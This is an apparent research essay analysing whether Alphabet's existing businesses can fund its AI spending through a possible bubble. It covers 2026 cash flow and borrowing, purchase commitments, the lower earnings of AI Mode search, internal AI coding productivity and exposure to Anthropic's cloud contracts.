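The shareholders' losses were typical of large technology companies. Of the ten largest technology stocks at the end of 1999, only one beat the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, over the next 19 years, according to Research Affiliates. That one was Microsoft, and by 2024 Oracle had also beaten the index, the investor Rob Arnott said in ThinkAdvisor (2024). The businesses themselves prospered. Zweig, in *When the Bubble Burst*, cites an estimate that technology companies made $608 billion of profit in the decade after the start of 2000. But the ten largest technology stocks alone were worth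 $2.4 trillion in March 2000, so investors had already paid for more profit than that.

Technology shares as a whole returned 14.1% a year over the 29 years to 2025, against 10.0% for the American market, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn't equate with bubbles*. At those rates, $1 would have grown to about $46 in technology and $16 in the wider market. But those 29 years began before the worst of the bubble, and they include the rise of companies that were small or did not exist in 2000. Investors who bought only the largest technology companies at the peak usually did not do as well as the sector.

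### How far the comparison holds

Four companies from one crash are a small, non-random sample. People remember Amazon because it survived, while dozens of online retailers that looked similar in 1999 have vanished. Drawing lessons only from survivors, known as survivorship bias, makes survival look easier than it was. Large companies failed as well. WorldCom, one of America's biggest telephone companies, went bankrupt in 2002 with heavy debts and falsified accounts.

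Mauboussin and Callahan (2025), in *Drawdowns and Recoveries*, studied the worst fall in the share price of each of more than 6,500 American companies between 1985 and 2024. About 54% of the shares never regained their old peak. The chance of recovery was 77% for shares that had fallen by 50% to 55%, but only 16% for those that had fallen by 95% or more, as Amazon's did. These odds are too high, because the study left out companies that went bankrupt or that stock exchanges had expelled. But it also included many small companies, and a giant such as Alphabet may well have better prospects than the average.

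Measuring from the peak also shows the companies' shares at their worst. Few people invested everything at the peak, and anyone who had bought Microsoft in the mid-1990s was still well ahead after the crash. The 17-year figure excludes Microsoft's later dividends, which shortened the wait for shareholders who kept them, and inflation, which lengthened it.

The biggest difference between Microsoft then and Google now is how much each had committed to spend. In June 2001 Microsoft's commitments for new buildings came to $181 million, less than 1% of its annual revenue. Even Cisco, at the end of a boom in network equipment, spent only about 10% of its sales on capital expenditure. Google is putting a far larger share of its revenue into data centres. Microsoft could withstand the crash because selling software required little new investment, and its cash grew in the meantime.

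## Can Google's own business still pay for its AI spending?

When Hassabis spoke in January 2026, Google's existing business paid for all of its AI spending and had tens of billions of dollars a year left over. By the third quarter it was $9.1 billion short of covering that spending, and Alphabet was borrowing and selling shares. Operating profit was 30% higher than a year earlier, but capital expenditure had more than doubled.

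### The accounts in January

The latest public results at the time of the Davos interview covered the third quarter of 2025. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2025) shows revenue of $102.3 billion and a net profit of $35.0 billion. Free cash flow was $24.5 billion. At the end of September, the company held $98.5 billion in cash and marketable securities (investments it can sell quickly) and owed $21.6 billion in long-term debt.

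The fourth quarter was just as strong. Alphabet reported on it on 4 February 2026, and Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) gives the profit of each part of the company:

| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Revenue ($bn) | Operating profit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Services (Search, YouTube, subscriptions, devices) | 95.5 | 40.1 |
| Google Cloud | 17.7 | 5.3 |
| Other Bets (Waymo's driverless taxis and other ventures) | 0.4 | −3.6 |
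| Alphabet as a whole | 113.8 | 35.9 |

The segments' profits add up to more than Alphabet's total profit because Alphabet does not charge about $5.9 billion of central costs to any segment. Google Services made more than seven times as much profit as Cloud, and search advertising alone brought in $63.1 billion of revenue. Hassabis was right that most of the money came from businesses that existed before the AI boom.

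In 2025 Alphabet's operations generated $164.7 billion in cash, and $73.3 billion remained after capital expenditure of $91.4 billion. It spent about $46 billion of that on buying back its own shares and about $10 billion on dividends. The buybacks gave Alphabet room to cut spending, because it could have stopped them in a slump without breaking a contract or dismissing anyone.

In March 2026, Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* reported that Google was funding a smaller share of its AI construction with debt than any of the other hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud computing at the largest scale. It credited Google's cash flow and concluded that Hassabis was the only head of a major AI laboratory who didn't have to worry about the bill, "for now".

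That qualification was wise. Alphabet's long-term debt had more than doubled in the last three months of 2025, to $46.5 billion, although its cash and securities had also grown, to $126.8 billion. On 4 February, less than two weeks after the Financial Times interview appeared, Alphabet announced capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026. Operating cash flow would have to grow by 6% to 12% from its 2025 level to cover that.

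An analyst asked that day whether Alphabet had a target for free cash flow, and Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, did not name one. She said the company looked at its cash flow and balance sheet when deciding how much to invest, and wanted to keep "a very healthy financial position".

### From surplus to shortfall

Capital expenditure then rose every quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Operating profit grew too, but cash did not keep up:

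| Quarter | Operating profit ($bn) | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Capital expenditure ($bn) | Free cash flow ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 31.2 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 35.9 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 24.6 |
| Q1 2026 | 39.7 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 40.8 | 39.0 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| Q3 2026 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

(Some rows are out by $0.1 billion because of rounding.)

Alphabet's free cash flow fell by more than half in the first quarter of 2026, even though cloud revenue grew 63%, as Pichai said on the *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter. Kataria (2026) notes in *Alphabet postQ* that revenue beat analysts' forecasts by 2.2%, but the shares still dipped because of the spending.

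Alphabet's second-quarter results also show that net profit can be a poor guide to cash. The company reported a net profit of $112.2 billion, nearly four times the figure a year earlier, mostly because its stakes in other companies had risen in value, which brought in no cash. Its operations generated about $39 billion in cash, which did not cover its spending on data centres.

For the third quarter the sum was:

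$42.3 billion − $51.4 billion = −$9.1 billion

Capital expenditure was 40% of revenue, up from 23% a year earlier. Over the first nine months of 2026, the company spent $4.8 billion more on long-lived assets than its operations generated.

### How a profitable company runs short

Alphabet's net profit for the third quarter was $26.5 billion, of which $26.2 billion belonged to ordinary shareholders after dividends on preferred shares. Rijo's figures make it possible to follow that profit down to the shortfall:

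| Third quarter of 2026 | $bn |
|---|---|
| Net profit | 26.5 |
| Add depreciation | 8.4 |
| Add staff pay in the form of shares | 8.6 |
| Add paper losses on investments | 9.0 |
| Add other adjustments | 7.2 |
| Subtract cash absorbed by working capital | −17.4 |
| **Operating cash flow** | **42.3** |
| Subtract capital expenditure | −51.4 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−9.1** |

Depreciation is the share of an asset's cost that accountants deduct from profit each year. It uses no cash, so the calculation adds it back and then subtracts what the company spent on new assets. Alphabet spent six times as much on new assets as it deducted in depreciation, so its profit reflected only a small part of the building programme.

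More of the cost will reduce profit later, because depreciation starts only when an asset is ready to use. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $145.3 billion of assets that were not yet in service, according to *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026). Depreciating them over six years would reduce profit by about $24 billion a year. The actual figure is probably lower because buildings last much longer than six years, but about 60% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in late 2025 went on servers, which wear out or become obsolete fairly quickly.

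Working capital is the money tied up in a company's day-to-day business, such as in unsold stock and unpaid customer bills. It absorbed $17.4 billion in the third quarter, after releasing $3.8 billion a year earlier. Part of the change came from inventory, which grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion nine months later. Alphabet's results announcement did not explain the increase, but the company has begun selling complete systems built around its TPU chips, and hardware sellers usually have to pay for parts before customers pay for the product.

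Without the effect of working capital, free cash flow would have been $8.3 billion. Google's position was therefore somewhat better than the third quarter suggested, provided that the customers take delivery and pay. Cisco had also stockpiled components, and its customers then stopped ordering.

Alphabet's capital expenditure figures count purchases only when the company pays for them, so the figures for the first half of 2026 excluded property and equipment that was on its books but not yet paid for. Those unpaid purchases totaled $29.1 billion at the end of June 2026, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

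### Where the money came from

In June 2026 Alphabet announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett built (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Alphabet had received only $49.6 billion from share sales by the end of June, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Ordinary shares brought in $30.5 billion, and the other $19.1 billion came from preferred shares, which pay 6.25% a year and must later convert into ordinary shares.

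Alphabet raised another $12.4 billion by selling shares in the third quarter, which brought the total to $62.0 billion. If these shares were part of the June deal, Alphabet still had about $23 billion of that deal left to raise.

Alphabet also borrowed heavily. It issued $56.2 billion of debt in the first half of 2026 and repaid $5.3 billion, then issued $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Alphabet财报* (2026) reports that long-term debt rose about 479% over the year to September, which implies a total of roughly $125 billion. On 2 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Alphabet taps European debt markets for a €6 billion bond sale* (2026) relayed a post on X about a further bond issue in euros.

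Data centres account for only part of this fundraising. Over the first half of 2026 as a whole, free cash flow was still positive, at $4.3 billion. But Alphabet spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions and $22.1 billion on stakes in private companies, neither of which counts as capital expenditure, and it saved some of the money it raised. In the third quarter it raised $41.1 billion, more than four times its cash shortfall.

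Alphabet was raising money well before it had to. Doing the same in February 2000 saved Amazon. Alphabet never has to repay the money it raised by selling new shares, and its notes listed on the Nasdaq fall due between 2028 and 2126, so lenders could not suddenly ask for most of this money back in a crash. The fundraising was a sensible way to stay solvent, and in that respect it strengthens Hassabis's claim.

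Shareholders bear the cost. In the first nine months of 2025 Alphabet spent $40.2 billion buying back shares, so each remaining share represented a slightly larger part of the company. In the same months of 2026 it bought back none and sold new ones. The dilution is small so far, with the number of ordinary shares rising by about 1% in the second quarter. But because Alphabet has already stopped its buybacks, it can no longer free up cash in an emergency by stopping them.

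Some of Google's savings could also lose value in the same crash that made it need the money. Cash and marketable securities reached $242.5 billion at the end of June 2026, almost double the figure six months earlier and far more than its long-term debt of $98.2 billion. Marketable securities accounted for about $90 billion of the increase, but Alphabet's purchases of them exceeded its sales by only about $10 billion. Most of the other $80 billion or so must have come from investments that rose in price or that Alphabet had become able to trade on a stock exchange.

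### The plans for 2026 and 2027

In July 2026 Alphabet raised its capital expenditure plan for the year to $195–205 billion, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by 华尔街见闻's *谷歌未来支出承诺飙升至8110亿美元*. It kept that range in October. It had spent $132.0 billion by the end of September, so staying within the range would require another $63–73 billion in the last quarter. If its operations generated $52.4 billion in cash that quarter, as they did in the last quarter of 2025, the cash would fall $11–21 billion short of the spending. If they generated no more than in the third quarter of 2026, the shortfall would be $21–31 billion.

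It is unclear where the figure that most alarmed readers, $300 billion in capital expenditure for 2027, came from. Gerut writes that spending "is expected to" reach that level, without saying who expects it. 凤凰网 attributes a forecast of more than $300 billion to Alphabet itself. But Gerut also reports that Ashkenazi promised more details on capital expenditure in the fourth quarter, which would be odd if she had just given a figure for the following year. The $300 billion is probably an analysts' forecast that one outlet mistook for the company's own.

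Alphabet's operations generated $179.5 billion in cash in the twelve months to September 2026. It would need 67% more to spend $300 billion a year without outside money or savings. Operating cash flow grew 13% in the first nine months of 2026. After another year of growth at that rate, Alphabet would still be almost $100 billion short of that amount.

### A trillion dollars of promises

Alphabet could scale back its plans, but it has already signed contracts for much of what it intends to buy. These purchase commitments do not appear on the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. They totaled $811 billion at the end of June 2026, nearly $500 billion more than three months earlier. By the end of September they had reached $924.4 billion, about twice Alphabet's revenue for the previous year.

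Sean gives a breakdown of the September figure:

- **Agreements with more than a year to run:** $802.1 billion. They include contracts that reserve suppliers' production capacity until 2032, with most of the payments due by the end of 2031. Energy contracts run for three to 26 years, the last of them until 2054, and generally oblige Alphabet to pay for a minimum amount whether it uses the power or not.
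- **The remainder, mainly open purchase orders:** $122.3 billion.

Of the $924.4 billion, Alphabet must pay $213.4 billion within twelve months. If it paid the rest by the end of 2031, its payments would average about $167 billion a year, slightly more than the cash its operations generated in 2025.

Leases that have not yet begun add another $130.5 billion, mostly for data centres and energy. They will start between 2026 and 2031 and run for one to 26 years.

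The press report *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts Alphabet's commitments at $1.08 trillion, about $25 billion more than the $1.055 trillion total of its purchase commitments and future leases. Leases that have already started might account for some of the difference. Alphabet's guarantees of other companies' bills can't have been counted in full, because they come to $98.5 billion and would raise the total to $1.15 trillion. The difference is about 2% of the total, too small to change the overall assessment.

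When the price or quantity in a commitment can vary, Alphabet counts the most it could have to pay and Amazon counts the least, so Sean warns against adding or comparing the companies' totals. Some of Alphabet's commitments are for electricity, video rights and stock for resale, which are ordinary running costs that it will deduct in calculating operating cash flow. Much of the rest is future capital expenditure, so adding the $924 billion of commitments to the $300 billion of planned spending would count some of the money twice.

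Even if Alphabet's true obligation were only half the published figure, it would be about as large as a year's revenue, and Google would be far more committed than Microsoft was in 2001.

### Did Google choose this?

Optimists think Google chose to run the shortfall because customers were waiting. Cloud revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $30.7 billion, and Dan Ives, a technology analyst quoted by Gerut, thought this "matters more than a lighter Search number". Pichai had said in February he expected Google to be short of computing capacity all year. He added that supply chains were getting slower, which is a reason to order early. Another analyst, Luke Lango, thought Alphabet had plenty of demand and that its difficulty was finding the money to meet it.

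The arithmetic partly supports them. If Alphabet had held its capital expenditure at the 2025 level of $91.4 billion, it would have had about $88 billion of operating cash left over in the twelve months to September 2026, more than in 2025. Google's business can easily pay for a very large AI programme, but not for the one Google has chosen.

However, Google made much of that choice when it signed the contracts. It could refuse to sign new ones if demand disappeared, and might negotiate out of some existing ones, as Cisco did. But the $213.4 billion due within a year is more than its operations generated in the past year, and investors would probably demand much better terms for new money during a crash. Lango, who was defending the company, conceded that it was now paying for AI "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash".

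Excluding Cloud makes the pessimists' case even stronger. Hassabis's argument depends on Google having a business that makes enough money without the AI boom, so Google Services is the better measure. Its operating profit exceeded Alphabet's total capital expenditure by about $12 billion in the last quarter of 2025, but fell short by about $12 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Nearly all of that change came from spending, since Google Services' operating profit was $39.2 billion, close to the $40.1 billion of the earlier quarter. Advertisers spend more before Christmas, so the small drop is not a sign of decline. But Cloud's operating profit roughly doubled over the same period, from $5.3 billion to about $11 billion, so the growth in Alphabet's profit since January came mainly from the business most exposed to a bubble bursting. David Wagner, a fund manager at Aptus Capital Advisors,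 wrote that "the problem is everything else" after praising Cloud's results.

If "enough" means enough to pay for Google's AI plans, the premise was therefore true when Hassabis relied on it but false by the autumn. A slump in January 2026 would have forced Google to stop buying back its shares. By October the buybacks had stopped, and a slump then would have forced Google to draw on its savings, borrow on worse terms or try to cancel orders for chips and data centres.

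## Does adding AI to Google's products make the business more productive?

By the autumn of 2026, AI was bringing Google more searches, but it is less clear whether AI was making search more profitable. Search revenue was still growing, but more slowly, partly because searches in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, earn less than ordinary ones. Google's fastest growth came from selling AI to other companies. Hassabis's argument doesn't cover that growth, because his premise was that AI improves Google's existing business. Inside the company, AI wrote most of the code, but Google DeepMind could not find a significant speed-up in its own progress.

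### How a search earns money

Most searches show no advertisements and earn nothing. When someone searches for something they might buy, such as flights to Lisbon, advertisers compete in an automatic auction for a place on the results page, and the winners pay only if the person clicks. So, roughly:

search revenue = searches × paid clicks per search × price per click

The price of a click depends on how much it is worth to advertisers. If one visitor in 50 buys something that earns a shop $100 of profit, the shop can afford to pay up to $2 per click. So Google can charge more if the visitors it sends are more likely to buy.

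Google has added AI to search mainly through AI Overviews, which are summaries above the ordinary results, and AI Mode, which replaces the list of results with a conversation. Both should increase the number of searches, because people can ask questions that a list of links would have answered badly. *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that AI Mode searches are about three times as long as ordinary ones, and that roughly one in five includes speech, an image or a document. Longer questions also reveal more about what people want, which could help Google choose better advertisements and raise the price per click.

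Adding AI to Search could reduce the number of paid clicks per search. Landymore (2026) points out in *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* that someone who has already read a full answer has little reason to scroll down to the advertisements. People also ask AI Mode questions long before they buy anything. Someone who asks how to choose running shoes is further from buying a pair than someone who searches for a particular shoe by name.

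### Search in 2026

Search and Cloud moved in opposite directions during the year. The table shows how much each one's revenue grew compared with the same quarter of 2025:

| Quarter | Search | Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 19% | 63% |
| Q2 2026 | 17% | 82% |
| Q3 2026 | 12% | 103% |

In the *Q1 2026 earnings call* in April, Pichai (2026) credited AI Mode and AI Overviews with bringing people back to Search more often. In October he reported that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, but he did not give the rate. But search revenue grew only 12%, to $63.4 billion, when analysts had expected 15%, according to Gerut. If it had grown 17% again, Google would have collected about $2.8 billion more in the quarter.

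Rijo found in Alphabet's quarterly filing that paid clicks rose 8% and the average price per click rose 4%, which together account for the revenue growth of about 12%. Over the first nine months of the year, the price also rose 4% but paid clicks rose 11%, so clicks must have grown 12% or 13% in the first half. The slowdown during 2026 therefore came from clicks, as one would expect if people were moving to a kind of search that shows fewer ads.

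However, a comparison with the previous year gives a different picture. In the third quarter of 2025, paid clicks and the price per click each rose 7%, according to a summary of that quarter's earnings call by VectorShift. A year later clicks were growing slightly faster than that, and it was the price that had slowed. Landymore's claim that fewer users click on the advertisements can be true only of the average search, because the total number of paid clicks went up. (The total also includes clicks in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app shop, so it is not a pure measure of search.)

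The slowdown also looks worse than it was because search had done so well a year earlier. Alphabet's search revenue grew 9.8%, 11.7% and 14.5% in the first three quarters of 2025. Measured over two years, growth slowed fairly mildly, from about 31% in each of the first two quarters of 2026 to 28% in the third.

Some advertisers have cut back sharply. Marshall Evans, who places search ads for small businesses, told the New York Times in an interview relayed by Landymore that spending for one client had dropped to $500 a month from $2,000 a month the year before, with the money moved to streaming services and Reddit. One client is weak evidence about a business of this size, particularly when advertisers as a whole were buying more clicks at higher prices. Search did fall below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time, but mainly because Cloud revenue had doubled.

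None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. Advertising revenue also depends on the economy and exchange rates, and a rise in searches can be misleading, because users may ask several follow-up questions in a conversation where one search would once have been enough. Google tests changes to Search on random groups of users, so it probably knows fairly precisely how AI Mode affects advertising revenue, but it has not published the results.

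### AI Mode's lower earnings

On its October earnings call, Google attributed the slowdown to exchange rates, changes in some industries' advertising spending, and the rapid growth of AI Mode, which earns less per search. 网易 published a Chinese translation of the call as *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026). In *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow* (2026), Forrester judged all but one of these reasons to be temporary. The exception is presumably AI Mode.

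AI Overviews seem to be less of a problem. In October 2025 Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said they earned money at about the same rate as ordinary search. Google has not made the same claim about AI Mode or disclosed how large the gap is.

An invented example shows how Google could get many more searches and hardly any more money. Suppose that ordinary searches produce five paid clicks per hundred, AI Mode searches produce two, and every click costs $2:

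| | Before AI Mode | After AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary searches | 1,000 | 900 |
| AI Mode searches | 0 | 300 |
| Paid clicks | 50 | 51 |
| Revenue | $100 | $102 |
| Revenue per search | 10 cents | 8.5 cents |

Searches rise 20%, but revenue rises only 2%, from $100 to $102, so revenue per search falls 15%. If the AI answers add more than $2 in costs, Google makes less profit than before.

Whether AI Mode adds revenue depends on how much an AI Mode search earns compared with an ordinary search, and how often it replaces one. In the example, an AI Mode search earns 40% as much as an ordinary one, and 33% of AI Mode searches replace an ordinary search. Google gains revenue because 40% is higher than 33%. If half of the 300 AI Mode searches had replaced ordinary ones, revenue would have fallen to $97.

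Schindler told analysts that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", as quoted in TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). He meant that people would not otherwise have made most of these searches, so fewer than half replace ordinary searches. This is encouraging, but it guarantees a gain only if an AI Mode search earns at least half as much as an ordinary one.

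Google expects the gap to narrow. Schindler said the extra searches would create more chances to earn money "over time". Google is bringing AI Mode ads to more countries, and in the United States it is introducing ads that appear during longer conversations. It is also building tools that would let people, or AI agents acting for them, buy things without leaving Google. Abu-Fadel notes that Alphabet has not released enough data to show how quickly any of this will work.

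Pichai argues for patience by pointing to the shift to phones, when Google first made a good product for small screens and worked out how to earn money from it later. The history supports him. Google's price per click fell throughout 2012 and 2013 as people moved to phones, where clicks were worth less to advertisers, but the number of paid clicks grew much faster and revenue kept rising. The comparison is imperfect because a phone search still led to a list of links with advertisements among them. In AI Mode, the answer replaces the list, so Google has to persuade people to click on something they may no longer need.

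The cost of AI answers has not yet noticeably reduced the profitability of Google's older products. Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, kept about 41% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 42% in the last quarter of 2025. This slightly overstates the division's profitability because Alphabet does not charge it for developing the company's general AI models. Still, if AI answers were extremely expensive to run, the margin should have fallen further by now.

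### AI that Google sells

Cloud revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts the division's operating profit at $11.1 billion, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier. Cloud's operating margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2%. The division accounted for about three fifths of Alphabet's revenue growth over the year, and Search for just over a quarter.

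These superb results mostly support a different argument from the one Hassabis made. Google was selling AI and the computing power to run it, and customers bought so much partly because of the boom. Google also earned its margin while customers were competing for scarce computing power, which would become cheaper if demand fell. Even without a slump, Google's managers expected pressure on the margin in the fourth quarter because the company would be renting more capacity from others.

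In part of Cloud, AI does help older products, much as Hassabis described. According to 网易's account of the October call, companies that use Gemini also buy more of Google's storage, databases, networking and security, which Google sold long before the AI boom. But Alphabet does not publish how much of Cloud's growth came from these services, so it is impossible to tell whether they would do well without the rest of Cloud.

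The Gemini app, also a new product, reached one billion users by October 2026, a year after Chrome Unboxed reported more than 650 million monthly users. Alphabet does not report the app's revenue. Serving each free user takes computing power, and Hassabis argued at Davos against putting advertisements in chatbots. The app is probably worth more to Google at present as a defence against ChatGPT than as a source of income.

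Businesses pay to build on Gemini. Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens (the word fragments that AI models read and write) a minute for outside developers and companies, more than four times as many as a year earlier. But usage can grow much faster than revenue because the price of a token tends to fall.

### Which gains would outlast a fall in AI investment?

The improvements to Search are the safest because they depend on models that Google has already trained and on advertisers such as airlines, insurers and shops, most of which do not depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI. A crash could even help Google by making computing cheaper. It might also force rivals that rely on raising money to restrict their free chatbots. Google would then be under less pressure to move people to AI Mode before it had worked out how to make money from it.

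The gap in AI Mode's earnings would also outlast a fall in share prices, because people who are used to asking long questions and getting full answers are unlikely to go back to lists of links.

Some of Google's cloud customers would be more likely than others to keep spending in a slump. A bank that uses Gemini to handle customers' questions more cheaply would have good reason to continue, perhaps more than before. A start-up that rents Google's chips with its investors' money would have to stop when the money ran out. Google expects sales of complete systems built around its TPU chips to grow a lot in 2027, but these sales look particularly exposed. Like Cisco's routers, the systems are bought by customers who want to expand and who can put off the purchase if their plans change.

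Search would probably survive as a very profitable business, but AI had not yet made its revenue grow faster than it had before the Davos interview.

### Google's own staff

Hassabis may also have meant that AI makes Google's employees more productive. The best evidence is a randomized trial that Google ran in 2024, when AI coding tools were much weaker. Google gave 96 of its full-time software engineers a complex programming task like those they might do at work, and let some of them use three AI features (Paradis et al., 2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*).

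Engineers using AI took about 21% less time on the task, after the researchers adjusted for other things that affect an engineer's speed. Random assignment makes it likely that AI caused the difference. But the confidence interval was wide, so the true effect could have been much smaller or larger. The researchers also warned that the result might not apply to other tools or later years.

Speeding up one task speeds up the whole job by less. If an engineer spent a third of the week on tasks like this one, saving 21% of that time would free 7% of the week. The other two-thirds would still go to meetings, deciding what to build and checking other people's work.

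AI writes much more of Google's code now than it did at the time of the trial. McKenna (2024) reported that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code in October 2024. A year later the share was nearly half, and by October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of productivity, because engineers still have to plan, check and repair that code, and writing more code doesn't necessarily make a program better.

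Pichai offered something closer to a measure of output on the October 2026 call. He said that in the few weeks before it, the Chrome, advertising and Search teams had used Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new model, to deliver 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. If both figures hold up, the gain is large. But Google chose which teams to mention, the period was short, and the amount of code delivered is still only loosely related to the code's value.

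Google DeepMind published a more sober assessment the same month, which Decrypt covered in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The laboratory's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up from AI. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Argon, had scored above the trend, but the laboratory attributed this to more computing power and more investment by the organization.

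Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory day to day, soon sounded more optimistic. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Pichai had also said on the October call that he expected recursive self-improvement to speed up model development over the following 12 months.

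These statements are partly compatible. AI could help the laboratory release models more often without making each year's improvement any larger, and things may have changed within a few weeks. Where the statements conflict, the October report deserves more weight, both because it was less flattering to Google and because it relied on an index and a count of code changes, while Kavukcuoglu was giving his own view in an interview.

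The October report is also relevant to what would happen in a crash. If Argon did well because Google gave it more computing power, cutting data centre spending would slow the research, however quickly the engineers could write code. AI tools would still help a laboratory do more with a smaller budget, but they do not yet seem able to substitute for funding.

Savings on staff would not pay for the data centres. In October 2025 Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, listed AI coding, slower hiring and less office space among the sources of continuing efficiency, but Google has not published how much AI saves. As a hypothetical example, if its engineers cost $60 billion a year and AI let it do the same work for a tenth less, the $6 billion saved would cover about 11 days of Alphabet's capital expenditure at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

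### Should Google disrupt its own search business?

A successful company can struggle to adopt a new technology that threatens its main product. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, called this the innovator's dilemma. The new product earns less at first and the company's best customers do not ask for it, so sensible managers keep investing in the old one. Newcomers with no old product to protect improve the new one until it takes over the market.

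Dias (2026) argues in *Nothing Is On Fire At Google* that Google may fall into this trap. Google has the data, chips and distribution to win in AI, but so did Microsoft, and Google's incentives may lead it to protect Search instead of disrupting it. Search advertising earns more than $60 billion a quarter, so the executives who run it have an obvious reason to be careful with it.

Hassabis had already responded to this worry at Davos, in the interview that accompanies Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026): "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will." He accepted that Google faced "a classic innovator's dilemma", but thought it had handled this well so far and was better off making the change on its own terms. He also said search was "more successful than ever", which was fair in January.

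Google's behaviour since then mostly supports Hassabis. Semafor's *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine* describes Google as briefly seeming caught in the dilemma in 2023. By late 2026 Google was promoting AI Mode even though it earned less per search and was slowing the growth of Google's most important source of revenue. If Google had cared only about protecting Search, it would have hidden AI Mode or kept it small.

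The invented example above also understates the case for self-disruption, because it assumes that nobody would leave Google if AI Mode didn't exist. Suppose the 100 people who switched to AI Mode for a search would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. Without AI Mode, Google would have been left with 900 ordinary searches and $90, so the $102 it makes with AI Mode would be an improvement of $12, not $2. The most important unknown in the dispute is how many people would really have left. If hardly anyone would have, Google has been weakening a strong business unnecessarily.

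*Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) reports on a study of more than 1,000 users, which found that Google was sending fewer clicks to websites and that people disliked the experience. Google isn't paid for most of those clicks, so the finding provides little direct evidence about advertising revenue. But if people are unhappy with AI Mode, Google may be disrupting itself without gaining the loyalty that was supposed to justify doing so.

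Nick Fox, the Google executive in charge of search, argued to Semafor that people who are about to buy something also want to hear from someone who has used it. If he is right, the searches that earn the most will keep leading people to other websites and to advertisements for longer than searches for simple facts will, so the change may be gentler than critics fear.

Even if Hassabis is right that replacing part of Search is better than letting a rival do it, Google's profits may suffer because the replacement could be a worse business than the original. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com whom Landymore quotes, thinks Google is turning the best business of the past decade into one "that doesn't have the same advantages". So far, search revenue and the price of a click are both still rising, which doesn't support his view. But Hassabis's claim that Google will be fine depends on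 Search paying for the company's AI research in a slump, and Google is changing how Search makes money before it knows how much the new version will earn.

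## How would failures at other AI companies reach Google?

By the autumn of 2026, a bubble could hardly burst among AI start-ups without affecting Google, although Hassabis's first premise, that the excess in AI investment lies mainly in start-ups, suggests that it could. Google was selling computing power to AI developers, guaranteeing other companies' data centre bills, and holding shares in Anthropic and SpaceX. But a bust would mostly damage Google's growth and reported profit, at least at first, because its most important AI customer had plenty of cash.

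That customer is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It is very different from the start-ups Hassabis warned about, with $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A bad year at Anthropic would probably matter more to Google than the failure of a dozen companies without products.

### How much of the backlog depends on Anthropic?

A company's backlog is the contracted revenue it has not yet earned. Google Cloud's backlog was $155 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). Alphabet reported that it nearly doubled during the first quarter of 2026, to more than $460 billion. By the end of September 2026, Alphabet's total backlog was $567.7 billion.

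Anthropic signed a large contract with Google in March 2026, just before the end of the quarter in which the backlog nearly doubled. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, took the terms from the prospectus that Anthropic amended on 2 November, before selling shares to the public. Anthropic must pay three cloud companies these minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity:

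| Supplier | Minimum ($bn) | Period | Average per year ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | 16.5 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | 11.0 |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | 6.7 |

Google's minimum is about 14% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure, and about a fifth of Alphabet's backlog. Anthropic's share of the backlog could be much higher, because it has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. If all of that were in the backlog too, Anthropic would account for nearly half. But Google is only one of the suppliers of this extra capacity (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*), so Anthropic's share is probably between a fifth and a half.

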